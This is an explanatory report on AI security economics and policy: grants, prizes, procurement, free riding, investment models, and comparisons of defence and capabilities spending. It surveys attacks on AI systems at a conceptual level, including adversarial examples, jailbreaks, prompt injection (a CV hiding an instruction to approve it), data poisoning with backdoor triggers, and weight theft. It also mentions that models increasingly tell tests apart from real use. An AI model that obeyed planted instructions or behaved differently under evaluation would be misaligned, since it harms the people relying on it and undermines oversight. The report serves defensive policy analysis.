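# Public-private partnerships and market incentives for AI security and adversarial defence

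## What is AI security, and what can a government do to get more of it?

AI security is the protection of artificial intelligence systems from deliberate attack. It covers a system's training data, its weights (the numbers it learns in training), its behaviour in use, and the tools it can operate, such as email accounts or databases. Private companies build most of these systems and make most of the decisions about how much to spend on protecting them. Governments that want more protection than companies choose to buy can fund research, cut taxes for firms that do it, offer prizes, buy secure products, or join companies in shared laboratories and information exchanges. People in the field use "public-private partnership" loosely for any such arrangement in which both sides contribute money, staff, computers or information.

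Computer security went through something similar a generation ago. The US National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) recounts that organisations connected their computers to the internet in the late 1990s much faster than they learned to secure them, partly because it was much easier to see what a new system did than to measure how safe it was. Better software practice, a cybersecurity profession, reporting rules and cyber insurance came later, after large break-ins. The experts behind that consultation expect AI to help attackers more than defenders in the near term, and think defenders will need new incentives if AI is to help them catch up.

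### Securing AI, and using AI to secure other things

A bank that tests whether a stranger can persuade its customer-service chatbot to reveal account details is doing AI security. If the bank uses an AI system to search its payment software for flaws, it is doing AI-enabled cyber defence, which means using AI to protect other software and networks. The bank might record spending on both as "AI security", but it could do either without the other.

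The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards and guidance, sorts the field under three keywords in its draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025). "Secure", the only one that is AI security in the strict sense, means protecting AI systems along with their training data, their suppliers and the other systems they depend on. The examples range from power grids that use AI to balance loads to restaurants that use it to take orders. "Defend" means using AI in security work, for instance to pick out the real threats from thousands of alerts. "Thwart" means withstanding attackers who use AI, perhaps to write convincing malicious emails, though the defences may not involve AI.

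The areas overlap, and NIST's announcement of the draft shows them as intersecting circles. An AI tool that reads network logs for signs of intrusion is itself an AI system, and an intruder may try to fool it. The National Academies also warn that AI-enabled security tools in general, if adopted in a hurry, can add new weaknesses to the networks they are meant to protect.

Official statements are less careful to separate securing AI from using AI for security. The White House released a national cyber strategy on 6 March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026). In the passage that Cyber Daily quotes, the administration promises to secure the "AI technology stack", including data centres, and then turns straight to AI-enabled tools for detecting and deceiving attackers. If Congress voted $100 million to carry out that passage,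 the total would not show how much was for protecting AI models.

### How attackers go after AI systems

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use. AI systems run on ordinary computers and have all the ordinary vulnerabilities, plus others that arise because they learn patterns from data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) catalogues the attacks that exploit this learning.

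An attacker can craft an input, called an adversarial example, that causes an AI system to make a mistake. A person looking at it will often notice nothing odd. Vassilev and colleagues list cases in which altered images caused vision systems to mistake stop signs for speed-limit signs and caused autonomous vehicles to swerve into oncoming lanes. An attacker can also target a chatbot with a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around the model's refusals.

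In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in material that an AI system will read. AI agents, which are programs that can take actions such as sending email, are vulnerable because they read web pages and documents that strangers wrote. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's AI to approve it. He doubts that anyone will ever fully fix this weakness, because a language model predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, and nothing in its design separates the user's instructions from the material it is working on.

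Other attackers act during training, by adding their own material to the data. Poisoned data can make a model worse in general or wrong about one chosen target. It can also install a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until it encounters the attacker's trigger, which in image recognition can be as simple as a white square. Vassilev says in a slide presentation that poisoning about 0.001 per cent of the data can induce failures. For a model trained on a billion documents, that would still mean planting 10,000. Fatima, in *Safeguarding AI*, a primer for policymakers, thinks that large models trained on varied data may be harder to poison than small specialised ones.

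Attackers can also steal a model. A thief who breaks into the developer's computers and copies the weights has the model itself without paying to train it, and can retrain it to drop its refusals. A slower method, model extraction, requires no break-in. The attacker sends the public service many questions and uses the answers to build an imitation or work out details of the original. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the computers themselves to conventional cybersecurity, and much of the protection against stolen weights is conventional, such as limiting who can access the file.

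Adversarial robustness is a system's ability to keep working as intended while someone tries to make it fail. Nobody can yet guarantee it. Cryptographers can prove that some ciphers are secure under stated conditions, but Vassilev and colleagues report that no comparable proofs exist for widely used machine-learning methods. Developers adopt most defences because they appear to work, and a new attack may defeat them. David C therefore warns buyers about any product whose maker claims it can "stop" prompt injection.

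This makes it harder for a government to pay for results, because it must first specify which result it will pay for. It can reasonably ask a supplier to show that a system resists a list of known attacks, but not that it is immune to prompt injection.

Older software suggests that a government may also have to pay for different things at different times. SQL injection, a way of sending unauthorised commands to a database through a web form, has a reliable fix. David C notes that it still took about a decade of breaches before websites generally had better defences. Research funding would have done little to help, because websites lacked a reason to use the fix. Research has more to offer against prompt injection, which has no complete fix.

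### What the policy tools pay for

Governments can require AI security measures as well as pay for them. The US federal government has so far chosen not to require AI developers to hold a licence. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a fact sheet on a June 2026 executive order, describes a voluntary framework for early government access to the most capable models and makes clear that the order authorises no mandatory licence. Without licensing, a government has to rely more on money, purchasing and in-kind help.

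A research grant covers the salaries, computing and other costs of a team working on a question, such as how to detect a backdoor, and the team keeps the money whether or not it finds an answer. Under a 20 per cent tax credit, a company that spends $10 million on qualifying research pays $2 million less tax. The government defines which research qualifies, but the company picks the projects, so a broad credit will mostly support research the company already finds worthwhile.

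In a prize competition, the sponsor announces a task and a sum, many teams attempt the task at their own expense, and the sponsor pays the winners afterwards. The sponsor doesn't need to know beforehand who is good at the task, which is an advantage in a young field, but it needs a way to judge the entries.

Governments also buy a lot of software for their own use. In ordinary procurement with security conditions, an agency pays for a product it needs anyway and requires the vendor to meet some standard of protection, such as independent testing before delivery. The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 stressed the need to remove vulnerabilities from the AI software the government purchases, as Cybersecurity Dive reports. Governments can also buy AI tools for cyber defence. The March 2026 US cyber strategy includes promises to adopt AI-powered tools for federal networks and to remove barriers to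 the government buying the best technology, according to Washington Technology's *Trump’s new cyber strategy details more offensive response to cyber threats* (2026).

When a product isn't on the market yet, an agency has two further options. Pre-commercial procurement is a contract that pays firms to develop and test the product. Typically the agency pays several firms for designs, pays the better ones to build prototypes, and takes fewer still to a field trial, without promising to buy anything at the end. An advance market commitment is a binding promise to buy a product that meets a stated specification, usually at a set price and up to a set quantity. The agency pays nothing for development. Such commitments are best known for their use with vaccines. They work only if developers believe the government will still honour the promise years later. For AI security, the hard part is writing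 the specification, for the same reasons that robustness is hard to certify.

Some tools pool resources. In a shared research laboratory, government, universities and companies work on the same problems, and a partner may contribute computers or access to models instead of cash. *AI Forge*, a research guide from DARPA, the US military's research agency, describes a current programme that aims to give university researchers models and computing on the scale used by frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose models. An information-sharing body collects reports of attacks from its members and warns the others. The R Street Institute's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America’s AI Action Plan* notes that the plan called for one devoted to AI threats. For information sharing, legal protection can matter as much as money. A 2015 US law protects companies from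 liability when they share signs of an attack, but the law firm Goodwin (2026) points out that it has repeatedly lapsed and been renewed temporarily.

| Tool | Who pays | What triggers payment | Who bears the risk of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research grant | Government, sometimes with a share from the recipient | Approval of a proposal, then costs as they arise | Mostly government |
| Tax credit | The company, which recovers part through lower tax | Qualifying spending on a tax return | The company, and government for the credited share |
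| Prize | Entrants pay for the work, the sponsor for the award | A winning entry | Entrants |
| Procurement with security conditions | The buying agency, through the price | Delivery of a product that meets the conditions | The vendor; the agency if it chose the wrong conditions |
| Pre-commercial procurement | Government, sometimes with a share from the firms | Completion of each stage of development | Mostly government |
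| Advance market commitment | Developers first, government on purchase | A finished product that meets the specification | Developers; government if the specification was wrong |
| Shared research laboratory | Government and partners, in cash or in kind | An agreed budget, usually by the year | All the partners |
| Information-sharing body | Government, members' fees or both | Running costs | Whoever funds it |

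The factor in the last column largely determines who takes part. A university group or start-up may have the best idea for detecting poisoned data but lack the money to work for two years on the chance of a prize. A frontier AI company can easily afford to wait, but the award may be too small to matter to it.

### Money that changes something

Economists judge such spending partly by its externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people other than the one who decides. If a developer skimps on guarding its weights and a thief uses the stolen model to attack hospitals, the hospitals bear a cost that the developer did not budget for. Economists also ask whether the spending produces a public good, which many people can use at once and which is hard to restrict to those who pay, such as a freely published method for spotting backdoors.

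Additionality is the spending or work that happens only because of public money. Suppose a developer plans to spend $10 million on testing its models against attack, and the government then gives it $4 million for the same purpose. If total spending on the tests rises to $14 million, the whole grant was additional. If the developer instead withdraws $4 million of its own, the total stays at $10 million. This is crowding out, in which public money replaces private money, and the grant has in effect paid for whatever the developer did with the money it saved. That could well be capabilities spending, such as a longer training run to make its AI systems more able. Crowding in is the opposite, in which public money draws in more private money. For example, the grant might lead the developer to add $2 million that it had not planned to spend, bringing the total to $16 million.

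The additional share of the grant is (*T* − *P*) / *G*, where *P* is what the developer would have spent without the grant, *G* is the grant and *T* is total spending afterwards. If *P* is $10 million and *G* is $4 million, the share is 0 when *T* is $10 million, 1 when it is $14 million and 1.5 when it is $16 million. A share below 1 means the grant crowded out some of the developer's own spending, and a share above 1 means it crowded in more.

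Every tool in the table can be tested the same way, by asking what would not have happened without the public money. For a prize, this means asking whether the winning team was already building its entry; for a purchasing condition, it means asking how many vendors met it before the agency wrote it down. In practice, *P* is hard to measure. Auditors can look up *G* and often *T*, but there is no record of what a company would have done without the subsidy, and a company applying for one has a reason to understate *P*. Researchers therefore estimate *P* from comparisons, for example with similar firms that applied for the same grant and narrowly missed it. Even a good estimate only measures spending. If a grant adds $4 million of testing and the testers find no weakness that an attacker could have used, the money was fully additional, but the system is no harder to attack than before.

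## Why might companies spend too little on AI security?

A developer that loses customers after a break-in bears that loss itself, so it will spend something to prevent one. Economists who think companies still spend too little on security usually argue that even a well-run company stops spending once another dollar would save it less than a dollar, although that dollar might save more in total for everyone the company's security affects.

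Most of this reasoning comes from ordinary computer security. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that perverse incentives cause at least as much insecurity as technical weaknesses do. People often trace the economic study of security to that paper, as he recalled in a later talk, *Security Economics*.

### Losses that fall on other people

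Anderson opens with fraud at cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to show that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible, so banks there grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud. They spent less on security than the European banks but used the money more effectively, so the size of a bank's security budget was a misleading measure of how well it was protected.

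Companies have less reason to prevent attacks that mainly harm strangers. Anderson cites an example from the economist Hal Varian, in which a computer owner might happily pay $100 for software that protects the machine but would hardly pay $1 to stop attackers from using it against Amazon. Companies that run AI agents face a similar choice. A hotel chain may lose some of its own records if an attacker takes over its email agent through a prompt injection, so it has good reason to guard against that. But if the attacker uses the agent to send malicious links to people who have never stayed at the hotel, the chain bears little of the damage.

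Anderson also thinks it can be rational for vendors to release insecure products. Where each new user makes a product more valuable to the others, an early lead can last for years, which encourages the attitude he describes as "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3". Security features also make work harder for the outside developers a new platform needs to attract. How far this applies to AI depends on how easily customers can change models. If a business can switch to a rival's model in an afternoon, the developer gains less from an early release and loses more from a scandal.

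### Buyers who cannot judge security

If customers could see which product was safer, they could pay extra for it. Anderson uses George Akerlof's 1970 model of the used-car market to explain what happens when they can't. Suppose 100 good cars are worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones are worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers have an even chance of getting either kind, so they offer $2,000. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, and once buyers notice that only bad cars are for sale, the price drops to $1,000.

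When a company chooses a customer-service chatbot, one vendor may have spent $1 million testing its product against attack and another nothing, while both call their products secure. If the buyer can't tell them apart, the careful vendor can't recover the $1 million through a higher price. Testing the products doesn't fully solve this problem. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that reliable testing before release has become harder because models more often distinguish a test from real use. The report's concern is mainly with dangerous capabilities, but a buyer who wants to know how a model will behave under attack has the same difficulty.

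Outside evaluators could help, though Anderson's experience with them was poor. The US government once evaluated secure computer systems itself, under a standard known as the Orange Book, and relied on the results. Under the later Common Criteria, vendors choose and pay a commercial laboratory, so they have a reason to look for the most lenient one. Anderson worked on about half a dozen disputed evaluations and did not find the scheme satisfactory in any of them. Disputed cases don't fairly represent all evaluations, but a government that wants trustworthy certificates for AI products should consider who pays the evaluator.

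### Free riding

Companies often benefit from one another's security work, so each may wait for someone else to do it. Varian (2004), in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, shows that the outcome depends on whether security is determined by the sum of everyone's efforts (total effort), the lowest effort (weakest link) or the highest (best shot). He discusses fines and liability rather than subsidies, but his results also suggest whom a government should subsidise.

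In the total-effort case, security depends on the sum of everyone's work. Suppose ten AI companies use the same open-source library, and the number of flaws left depends on the total hours they spend looking. Each company will search only while another dollar of searching saves it at least a dollar. When the last one stops, another dollar would still save the ten companies together almost $10. In Varian's simple version, the company with the most to gain relative to its costs does all the searching, even though another company may be able to search more cheaply. Varian would fine the company that can search most cheaply if a failure occurs, and by the same logic a subsidy should go to that company too, even if another company uses the library more. As more companies use the library, the best amount of searching rises but the amount that companies choose does not, so the gap grows.

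Stolen weights are closer to the weakest-link case, in which security depends on the least effort anyone makes. If three cloud companies each host a copy of a model, a thief needs only one copy. No host gains by being much more careful than the worst, so the host with the least to gain relative to its costs sets the level for all three. A grant to the best-protected host would achieve nothing, so the government has to fund the worst-protected one or set a minimum standard. Varian finds that such a standard, with liability for anyone who falls below it, can bring everyone up to the best level. If all the hosts have identical costs and benefits, however, free riding isn't a problem, because the level they would sensibly choose for themselves is already the best one.

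In the best-shot case, only the greatest effort counts. If several teams publish methods for detecting backdoors in AI models, users can adopt the best and ignore the rest. Varian shows that the incentives are the same as for total effort, so one contributor does the work while the others wait. A government that knows which team can do the work at the lowest cost should fund only that team, since ten small grants might produce ten mediocre methods. Governments often won't know this, which is a reason to fund several teams at first or offer a prize.

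Varian also considers companies that act in turn and can watch each other. In the total-effort case, a company that moves first can decline to contribute and leave the work to a rival that cares about the result. Security is then no better than when all the companies decide at once, and may be worse.

### Research that rivals can use

Other companies can benefit especially easily from a new defence. Suppose a developer could spend $5 million to find a better protection against prompt injection, which would save it $3 million and save its rivals $20 million. The research would save $23 million in total, but the developer would lose $2 million on it unless it could charge its rivals.

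Richard Nelson in 1959 and Kenneth Arrow in 1962 gave the classic versions of this argument. Nelson wrote about basic research, whose results often prove useful in fields far from the sponsor's own business. Arrow pointed out that knowledge is hard to sell because a buyer can't judge an idea before hearing it and no longer needs to pay after hearing it. Patents and secrecy let companies keep some of the benefit, but in security, secrecy leaves everyone else exposed to an attack that the developer knows how to stop.

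### How large could the shortfall be?

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, offer a way to put numbers on a company's choice. Let *v* be the probability that an attack succeeds if the company spends nothing extra on security. Let *L* be the loss from a successful attack, multiplied by the probability that anyone attacks at all. The company spends *z* dollars, which lowers the probability of success from *v* to *S*. In the simplest version of the model,

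*S* = *v* / (*az* + 1)

where *a* measures how quickly spending reduces the risk. If *a* is 0.00001 per dollar, the first $100,000 cuts the probability to half of *v*, and the next $100,000 cuts it only to a third.

Spending reduces the expected loss by (*v* − *S*)*L*, so the net benefit to the company is (*v* − *S*)*L* − *z*. The company should go on spending until one more dollar reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar. Taking the derivative with respect to *z* and setting it to zero gives

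*avL* / (*az* + 1)² = 1

and therefore

*z*\* = (√(*avL*) − 1) / *a*

Suppose a company expects one attack, with *v* = 0.4, *a* = 0.00001 and a loss to itself of $10 million. Then *avL* is 40, its square root is about 6.32, and the company spends about $532,000. At that level of spending, the attack has a 6.3 per cent chance of success.

If a successful attack would also cost other people $30 million, the same formula with *L* at $40 million gives the best spending for everyone together. This is about $1.165 million, which lowers the chance of a successful attack to 3.2 per cent. The additional $632,000 would reduce expected losses by about $1.265 million, but only a quarter of that, $316,000, would go to the company, so it would be $316,000 worse off. A grant for the extra protection would have to be at least $316,000 to make up the difference.

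The total loss in the example is four times the company's own, but the best spending is only about 2.2 times what the company chooses. Spending in this model grows roughly with the square root of the loss, so large harm to outsiders doesn't always mean an equally large shortfall. The shortfall is worst when the company has little at stake. With the same *v* and *a*, a company that would lose $250,000 or less spends nothing. If the company would lose $250,000 and outsiders would lose $30 million, the best spending is $1 million.

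Better technology can do more to prevent successful attacks than a bigger budget. If public research produced tools that made *a* four times as large, the original company, still counting only its own $10 million, would cut its spending to about $291,000, but the chance of a successful attack would fall to 3.2 per cent. An evaluator who looked only at whether the company spent more would miss this benefit and judge the research programme a failure.

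Gordon and Loeb also examine a formula, *S* = *v*^(*az* + 1), in which very vulnerable assets are extremely expensive to protect. In one of their examples, with *L* at $400,000, the company spends money only if *v* is between about 0.1 and 0.7. Below that range the asset is already safe enough, and above it the money does too little good. The latter may be true of prompt injection, so a company that spends little on preventing it may have no defence worth buying.

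### The 37 per cent rule

In the model's best-known result, Gordon and Loeb prove that, for the formulas they study, a company should never spend more than 1/*e*, or about 37 per cent, of the loss it would expect without any extra security. For the simple formula in the example, the ceiling is 25 per cent. The company in the example spends $532,000, which is 13 per cent of the $4 million loss it would otherwise expect.

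The 1/*e* figure is easiest to derive by assuming that each dollar spent on security removes the same fraction of the remaining risk. If the first dollar reduces the expected loss by *u* dollars, the best amount to spend, as a share of the original expected loss, is ln(*u*)/*u*. This share is small when *u* is near 1, because security spending barely recovers its cost, and when *u* is very large, because a little money removes most of the risk. It peaks at 1/*e* when *u* equals *e*.

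The most a company should spend on security depends on whose losses are counted. *Externalities and the Magnitude of Cyber Security Underinvestment by Private Sector Firms* (2015) adapts the model to examine how losses to others change this limit from society's point of view. In the example above, 37 per cent of the company's own expected loss is about $1.5 million, while 37 per cent of everyone's expected loss is about $5.9 million. A manager who applied the rule only to the company's own losses would therefore set the limit too low.

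The ceiling also does not hold for every way in which spending might reduce risk, a question Gordon and Loeb left open. Willemson writes in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* that Kjell Hausken found the first counterexamples, using curves of risk against spending that depart considerably from the original assumptions. Willemson then found some that keep to those assumptions. He starts with a threat that a fixed sum can remove completely, and shows that the best spending can come close to 50 per cent of the expected loss. If he drops a technical requirement about the smoothness of the curve, it can come close to 100 per cent. In that extreme case each dollar removes nearly as much risk as the one before it, so a company that gains from the first dollar gains from almost all of them.

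Willemson sees no reason to assume that Gordon and Loeb's formulas match any real threat, and his objection applies to the worked example too. The example shows how losses to others can lead to too little spending on security, but its dollar figures depend on an assumed curve. Gordon and Loeb also exclude catastrophic losses and the protection of national assets, so their method may suit decisions about protecting a customer database but is a poor guide to protecting a model that could help someone attack a power grid.

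### Providers and the firms that build on their models

In Gordon and Loeb's model, a company makes its decision alone, but many AI products involve at least two companies, one that trains a general-purpose model and another that builds a product on it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider that sells access to several competing firms. Its definition of "safety" includes training a model to resist adversarial inputs and to refuse to help with misconduct, but also covers matters outside AI security, such as toxic language. Tsoy's formula for the cost of accidents is mathematically the same as one of Gordon and Loeb's.

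Tsoy gives the example of travel agencies that use chatbots. A chatbot might give a customer unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking, which could damage the agency's reputation or lead to fines. In Tsoy's model, the chatbot's provider first decides how much safety training to do. Each agency then negotiates a fee, decides how much further training to do with its own data, and competes for customers. An agency's training helps only that agency. The provider's training helps them all, but its data fit each agency's work less well. At one setting of the model, 10,000 of the provider's examples do as much good as 100 of the agency's own.

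The provider may do too little training because it pays the whole cost and receives only part of the benefit. Suppose extra training would cost $800,000 and be worth $100,000 to each of ten agencies. The training is worth doing, since the agencies would gain $1 million in total. But if the provider can capture only half of that in fees, it would earn $500,000 and so wouldn't do the training. Together, the agencies would be willing to make up the difference, but they don't because each negotiates only its own fee, after the provider has decided.

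Competition, by contrast, pushes the agencies to train more. An agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs, so it can take customers from its rivals. It counts those customers as a gain, but much of that gain is another agency's loss, so each agency trains more than would maximise the industry's total profit. With five agencies, products halfway along Tsoy's scale of similarity, and the same simple curve as in the worked example, the formulas give a safety level about 53 per cent above the industry optimum.

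The industry optimum counts only profits. If the calculation also includes the benefit that customers get from cheaper products, the same five agencies fall about 3 per cent short of the optimum. This calculation still leaves out the harm that accidents do to customers. Tsoy considers that harm separately and finds that it can raise or lower the best level of safety. It can lower it because safer chatbots cost less to run, so agencies sell more, and more sales can bring more accidents. Competition can also reduce safety by cutting the profits that agencies use to pay for it.

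When the provider does more training, the agencies cut back their own by an equivalent amount. As long as the agencies are still doing some, the provider's extra work saves them money but leaves the finished chatbots as safe as before. An audit that forces the provider to meet a minimum can therefore raise the industry's profits without making the chatbots safer. They become safer only if the provider's minimum exceeds the level that the agencies would have reached anyway.

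A minimum standard for the finished chatbots has a more direct effect. Agencies that would fall below it have to do more, and the provider does at least as much as before. Under either kind of rule, very strict requirements could lead the agencies to give up the model or the provider to leave the market.

Fines for accidents increase safety training and reduce profits, but Tsoy finds that it makes little difference who is liable for a given accident. If a government moves part of the agencies' existing liability to the provider, the provider charges higher fees to cover it and nobody trains more.

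Taxpayer-funded subsidies can increase both safety and profits, but they have to go to the right company. If the agencies still do some training themselves, subsidising them makes the chatbots safer, while subsidising the provider would mostly replace the agencies' work. If the agencies rely entirely on the provider, the subsidy should go to the provider. Tsoy suggests that the government could recover some of the cost by taxing the companies that benefit.

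These results rest on strong assumptions. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes perfect enforcement, with an auditor who can measure what the rule requires, which is a lot to assume for adversarial robustness. In the model, the firms are all alike, and none can use AI to drive the others out of the market. Accidents also become rarer smoothly as training data grow, whereas a deliberate attacker would look for whatever the training had missed. The paper is pure theory, so its most useful lesson is probably that a subsidy to one company can replace another company's effort.

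### Reasons to think companies spend enough

In Tsoy's main model, the provider's reputation does not suffer when an agency's chatbot fails. Defenders of the market would dispute this assumption, because if a frontier AI company's agent leaked one bank's files, other banks would hear of it and might leave. Large customers can also hire specialists to examine a product before they sign a contract, which makes them much less like Akerlof's car buyers.

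Developers also have a motive to protect their weights from theft, since the weights may be their most valuable property. If a theft would cost the developer $200 million and other people $30 million, then with the same *v* and *a* as before, the developer would spend about $2.73 million, 7 per cent less than the best level of $2.93 million. The shortfall was 54 per cent in the earlier example, where outsiders bore most of the loss.

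A company can also spend too much from society's point of view. If a thief is choosing among several developers, better defences at one may only divert the thief to another. Each developer then has a reason to outspend the others, though the total number of thefts may hardly change.

These arguments are strongest where the company is the main victim and knows when something has been stolen. They are weaker for misuse that harms strangers. An attack damages a company's reputation only if someone discovers it and traces it back to the company, and a company may not notice that its model weights have been stolen, because copying them leaves the originals in place. Small customers can't afford security specialists. Companies therefore probably underspend on some kinds of AI security but not others, and public money would probably do more good if spent on stopping hijacked agents from attacking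 outsiders than on protecting trade secrets.

There isn't yet enough evidence to say by how much companies underspend on AI security. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025, 12 companies published or updated frontier AI safety frameworks, which describe how they plan to manage risks from more capable models. Most such efforts are still voluntary rather than required by law. But a published plan doesn't show how much a company spends on security, let alone how much would be enough. To calculate a shortfall, a government would need to know what attacks cost outsiders and how much additional spending reduces the risk. Gordon and Loeb concede that even for ordinary information, there is no simple procedure for estimating the probabilities involved.

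Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments. AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly, so governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. If a subsidy turned out to pay for work that companies would have done anyway, a three-year grant would be easier to correct than a permanent tax credit.

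## How much is spent on defence, and how much on capabilities?

Nobody can yet calculate the shortfall in AI security directly, so some organisations compare global spending on defence with global spending on capabilities. Capabilities spending is far larger on any count, but the ratio depends on what each total includes. Figures for 2026 can put it at 14 to 1 or at more than 3,000 to 1.

### The capabilities side

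Amazon, Alphabet (which owns Google), Meta and Microsoft own many of the data centres that AI runs on. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the companies' own guidance and finds that, at the end of October 2026, they planned $720–740 billion of capital spending for the year, up from about $640 billion in January. The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* gives a slightly higher figure and describes all of it as AI spending, which is an exaggeration. Amazon, for example, expects most, but not all, of its $220 billion to go to its cloud division, whose customers also use the servers for ordinary computing.

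The frontier AI companies have large budgets of their own. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent $9.74 billion on research and development in the first half of 2026, according to R&D World. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reports that it spent almost $9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the same six months, compared with $7.3 billion in all of 2025. That spending had reached $18.8 billion by the end of September, according to the investor research site Sacra. The research and computing figures probably overlap, since AI research uses a lot of computing.

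OpenAI's costs in 2025 were $34 billion, according to a leaked financial statement reported in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Nearly half went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of computing. Adding OpenAI's costs to Microsoft's capital spending would therefore count some of the same servers twice, once when Microsoft bought them and again when OpenAI rented them.

### The defence side

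The research firm Gartner (2026) forecast in August that customers would spend $2.8 billion on products that secure AI in 2026, 83 per cent more than in 2025, and $4.8 billion in 2027. In May, Gartner (2026) put spending on "AI cybersecurity" at $51.3 billion for 2026. Software Strategies Blog, which summarises Gartner's reports, explains that this category combines products that secure AI with security products that use AI. Subtracting the first group leaves about $48.5 billion for the second, so using the $51.3 billion figure for spending on securing AI would overstate it about eighteenfold.

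Even the $2.8 billion includes some spending that has little to do with attackers. About $275 million of it is for AI governance platforms, and Gartner says the market as a whole helps organisations use AI safely, responsibly and in line with regulations. Nearly half the total falls under "other". The forecast also leaves out work companies do with their own staff.

Investment in AI security start-ups is harder to use as a measure of defence spending. Gartner expects larger cybersecurity companies to buy many of these start-ups, but the purchase price goes to founders and investors, not to security work. Venture funding does pay for work, including sales. However, if a start-up spends $20 million of venture money on a product and then sells $20 million worth of it, adding the investment to the sales would count the same product twice.

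Public budgets are small by comparison. The UK's 2025 Spending Review gave £240 million to the AI Security Institute, which studies advanced AI and tests ways to reduce its risks, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. That is £80 million a year if it covers three years. The same settlement included up to £500 million for a unit to support "national AI champions". The UK has one of the best-funded institutes, yet its government set aside up to about twice as much for building up AI companies.

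*Unlocking Public-Interest Research on Cyber-Capable AI* (2026), a white paper the Paris Peace Forum produced with the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), has the fullest list of philanthropic funding. It puts philanthropic funding for AI safety and security research at about $200 million a year. Much of this supports AI safety, which concerns whether systems behave well even when nobody is attacking them. In July 2026, the Hewlett Foundation pledged $100 million over five years, with the defence of critical infrastructure against AI-enabled threats as a core priority. That priority is closer to what NIST calls "thwart" than to AI security.

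| Side | Spending | Amount | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft | $720–740 billion | 2026, planned as of October | Fitzgerald |
| Capabilities | Anthropic's research and development | $9.74 billion | First half of 2026 | R&D World |
| Capabilities, partly | Anthropic's computing and infrastructure | $18.8 billion | January to September 2026 | Sacra |
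| Capabilities, partly | All of OpenAI's costs | $34 billion | 2025 | Cape Fear Advisors |
| AI security | Products that secure AI | $2.8 billion | 2026, forecast in August | Gartner |
| AI-enabled cyber defence | Security products that use AI | About $48.5 billion | 2026, by subtraction | Gartner |
| AI safety and security | UK AI Security Institute | £240 million | 2025 Spending Review period | Civil Service World |
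| AI safety | Research programme of Canada's AI safety institute | About C$27 million | Institute launched in 2024 | Paris Peace Forum |
| AI safety and security | Philanthropic research funding | About $200 million | Per year | Paris Peace Forum |
| Mostly cyber defence | Hewlett Foundation initiative | $100 million | 2026–2031 | Paris Peace Forum |

The rows can't be added up to give a total for defence or capabilities, because several overlap and the public ones are incomplete. The white paper finds that there is no shared map of what governments and foundations fund. It describes institutes in Germany and Japan that evaluate models but don't fund outside research. Italy has earmarked up to €1 billion for AI and cybersecurity together, but the money goes to companies as venture capital.

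### Papers on attack and papers on defence

Research effort can also be measured in publications. In *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, Zhang (2026) counted the papers on attacking and defending AI systems in the bibliographies of 16 surveys, each covering part of the field. Zhang classified the papers mostly by title and by how the survey described them, and classified those containing both an attack and a defence by their main contribution. After removing duplicates, Zhang counted 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, or 1.24 attack papers for every defence paper.

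The ratio varied enormously by topic:

| Topic of the survey | Attack papers | Defence papers | Attacks per defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks by someone who can query a model but not see inside it | 172 | 5 | 34.4 |
| Inferring private facts about the training data | 45 | 6 | 7.5 |
| Finding out whether a language model trained on a given text | 43 | 8 | 5.4 |
| Copying a model by measuring the hardware it runs on | 70 | 16 | 4.4 |
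| Copying a model from a user's device | 30 | 26 | 1.2 |
| Filters against jailbreaks | 35 | 58 | 0.6 |
| Mathematical guarantees of robustness | 19 | 162 | 0.1 |

Much of this variation comes from the surveys' different scopes. A survey of attacks cites attack papers, as Zhang acknowledges, and the defence-heavy surveys are mostly about a particular kind of defence. The overall ratio therefore depends on which surveys are included. If a paper counts once for every survey that cites it, the totals are 787 attacks and 563 defences, a ratio of 1.4. Leaving out only the first survey in the table would lower the ratio to 1.1, and leaving out only the last would raise it to 1.9.

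Zhang also reports an average of 2.15 attack papers per defence paper in 15 other surveys, but averaging ratios exaggerates the imbalance. For example, two surveys with attack-to-defence ratios of 4 to 1 and 1 to 4 balance out, but their average ratio is about 2.1. In total, the 15 surveys cite 627 attack papers and 374 defence papers, or 1.7 to 1.

The comparison between conferences is more informative about academic rewards. Among the papers that the first 16 surveys cite, those from security conferences and journals include 189 on attacks and 90 on defences. Those from AI venues are nearly even, at 332 and 297. At NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest machine-learning conferences, defence papers outnumber attack papers. CVPR, a computer vision conference, is an exception, with 4.6 attack papers per defence paper. Zhang counts only published papers, so some of the difference may come from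 what researchers choose to submit to each conference.

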